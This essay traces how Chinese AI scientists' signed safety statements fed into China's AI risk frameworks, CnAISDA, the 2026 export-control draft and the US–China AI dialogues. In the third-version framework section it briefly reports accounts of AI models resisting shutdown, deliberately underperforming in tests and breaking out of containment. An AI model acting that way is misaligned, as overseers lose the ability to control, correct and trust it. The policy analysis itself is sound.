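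*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's second version warned that extremists could obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI. The second version also called for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. This last idea resembles the Ditchley demand for rapid shutdown. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

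The framework's attention to loss of control could have come from sources other than Ditchley. Zhang Jun had asked for a pause button at the Security Council three months before the Ditchley meeting, and the framework's many contributors included government technical bodies, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Loss of control is only one of nearly thirty risks in the framework, which is not binding, although TC260 tends to turn such guidance into standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer judged that China still gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice.

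In the third version, from September 2026, TC260 wrote about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, and asked whether its speed and direction might get beyond human control. MIRI reports that TC260 also covered industry accounts of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly in tests or broke out of their containment. By then, Chinese standard-setters had another reason for concern, because companies were reporting behaviour that scientists in 2023 could only predict. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reported that warnings from researchers at Anthropic had drawn attention in China.

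### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the institution the signatories can most plausibly claim as their own. It launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao, hosted the event. MIRI lists Xue, Yao and Zeng among the association's leaders. Its April and July 2026 editions dated the founding to June 2025, when Singer and colleagues published the paper MIRI cites on the association. MIRI corrected the date in October.

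Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes in other countries, set up "with government support". The best known of those, the British institute, began with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests companies' models. By contrast, in mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. It is a network of existing institutions, with a phone number and address at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to be only in English.

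Singer and colleagues think the chief purpose of China's AI safety institute is to represent the country in international discussions, and that the government supported it mostly because it wanted to take part in them. Chinese officials had feared exclusion from global rule-making long before 2023. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the Bletchley summit with a Chinese delegation present, and ten jurisdictions had one by the Paris summit. China would probably have wanted its own even if no Chinese scientist had signed any of the statements.

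The signatories' influence is easier to see in what CnAISDA said. When France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. The document CnAISDA shared in Paris called for scientific agreement on red lines, a way to curb the spread of dangerous models, and "early warning thresholds" for any system that might create "catastrophic or existential risks". The Chinese version uses the Ditchley statement's term, 生存性风险, but asks only for early warning, without mentioning thresholds. Yao, Xue and Zeng probably had some influence on this language. The document also made the United Nations the central platform for governance, which the government wanted but the Ditchley statement had not proposed.

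The association's name shows how its founders accommodated official priorities. Safety comes before development in English, and development comes before safety in Chinese.

China's nearest equivalent to a new safety regime in 2025 was a set of voluntary commitments published by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Seventeen Chinese companies signed them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues count the commitments as a victory for the policy entrepreneurs, but describe the question of whether CnAISDA could change domestic policy as "definitively unanswered".

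### New rules in 2026

Chinese regulators did more in 2026, though little of it matched what the scientists had asked for. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on a state-led set of tests for data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in large models. These are serious product faults, but they are very different from loss of control.

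The proposal most directly relevant to frontier AI is a set of draft export controls that the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published on 16 October. It covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately, while the public had a month to comment on the draft.

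According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a frontier model would need an export licence under the draft list if it met any one of three conditions: it had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), it was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, or it ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. The Ditchley signatories wanted a capability threshold for registration but didn't say how to measure it. The draft offers a workable measure, but it applies only when the technology leaves China, so a laboratory could train and use the same model at home without a licence.

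The draft would ban Chinese companies from exporting AI that is very good at cyberattacks, escaping from test environments or copying itself. The scientists at the Beijing meeting went further on self-replication, one of their red lines, and wanted to prohibit anyone from developing such a system.

A Commerce Ministry spokesperson gave reasons for the draft export curbs that the scientists would recognise, including preventing non-state actors from attacking critical infrastructure and making sure that AI "remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But the draft also covers solar panels and gene therapies, fields in which China has a growing lead, and it exempts open-source technology that is already public. A wish to protect China's commercial advantage explains this combination better than fear of losing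 control of AI.

### What became of the group

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang HongJiang, the four mainland signatories at Ditchley, also signed the Beijing and Venice statements, as did Xue. Gao Qiqi and Zhan Xianyuan signed neither statement. In September 2024, the Venice signatories asked for international emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers and research into how to verify them. Zeng now runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models. Yao heads Tsinghua's new College of AI.

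The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University lists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signers of the meeting's statement, which differs greatly from the one they signed at Ditchley.

| | Ditchley, October 2023 | London, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Misuse, and loss of control of future systems | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors |
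| When | The coming decades | Within a year, for some state-level cyberattack abilities |
| What triggers action | Red lines for behaviour or capability | Thresholds for cyber capability |
| What then happens | Shutdown of the system and all its copies | Tests before release, and a delay if necessary |
| Open models | Register copies and modified versions | Delay some releases; keep dangerous biological knowledge out of training data |
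| Safety funding | At least one third of AI research budgets | Sustained funding, with no set share |
| Existential risk | AI "may pose" one | Not mentioned |

The London signatories mentioned loss of control only in their last paragraph, as one of the broader risks ahead, and did not ask for registration or red lines. Most of their requests were practical steps against attackers, such as giving trusted defenders early access to new models so they can repair weaknesses, and requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. On one point they were firmer than in 2023. They wanted governments and developers to write the thresholds for testing and delay into a "legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary commitments alone.

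The London text also gave the United States and China a "particular responsibility" for coordination, whereas the Ditchley statement had named no country. Coordination is easier against criminals and terrorists, because both governments want to stop them and neither has to admit that its own companies might lose control of their products. The London text may therefore be more useful to diplomats, but it contains much less about the danger that made the 2023 statements unusual.

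Yao and Zhang had not necessarily stopped worrying about loss of control. Each meeting has had its own subject, and the Shanghai meeting only nine months earlier was about deception by AI systems. AI had also become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the signatories were responding to a danger that already existed.

As with the Ditchley statement, the Chinese and English texts do not quite match. Tsinghua AIR published both and called the Chinese the official translation. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English, but hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命) in the Chinese. Some damage from cyberattacks is "now likely" in the English and already hard to avoid (难以避免) in the Chinese.

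### Capitol Hill and the talks between governments

On 30 April, less than two weeks after the London meeting, Xue and Zeng made the argument to American politicians at Senator Bernie Sanders's public meeting on Capitol Hill. They spoke with Max Tegmark and David Krueger, the two signers of the May statement whom Zhang Ya-Qin had hosted in Beijing in 2023. Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. MIRI dates the video of the event to 29 April, perhaps because of the time difference between Washington and Beijing.

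Xue focused more on what the two countries could do. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG, he argued that the real competition is over who can build the most capable and safest AI, not between countries. He proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks jointly. He also defended Chinese regulation, which he said had begun with general principles and moved to specific rules as the technology developed. These remarks could have come from either an independent scientist or a diplomat representing China.

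Two weeks later, Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After another summit that month, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

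In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China planned to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, which also reported the planned channel. He added that the two sides should have no illusions about their differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

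According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The military agreement extends one from November 2024, in which Xi and Joe Biden agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

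It is unknown whether either government took the ideas for the testing exchange and the incident channel from the scientists. Both measures are close to what Xue had proposed in Washington, and the scientists had asked for international coordination since 2023. But many others had suggested such measures, and a treasury secretary announced them after talks held alongside trade negotiations. The scientists had kept the ideas in circulation between two hostile governments, which is the purpose of track-two dialogue.

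### How people cite the signatures now

MIRI uses the signatures as evidence of China's attitude. It cites Zeng's signatures on the pause letter and the May statement in the October 2026 edition of its memo, alongside remarks by Xi, Premier Li Qiang and other officials, though the signatures show only what Zeng wanted. MIRI leaves out the Ditchley statement, which would have supported its case better because Yao and three other mainland scientists signed it and it was about international coordination.

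MIRI also writes that China has signalled its willingness to engage since at least 2017. If so, the 2023 signatures reflected an existing attitude and need not have changed anything. Singer and colleagues, however, treat the signatures as a cause, though they add that growth remained the first priority.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects each government to act on safety when it believes its own national security requires it. He does not rely on the signatures, and he thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", he writes, the Americans cannot take their word for it, but they can judge from the conversation whether the other side has thought hard about the danger and begun to build safeguards.
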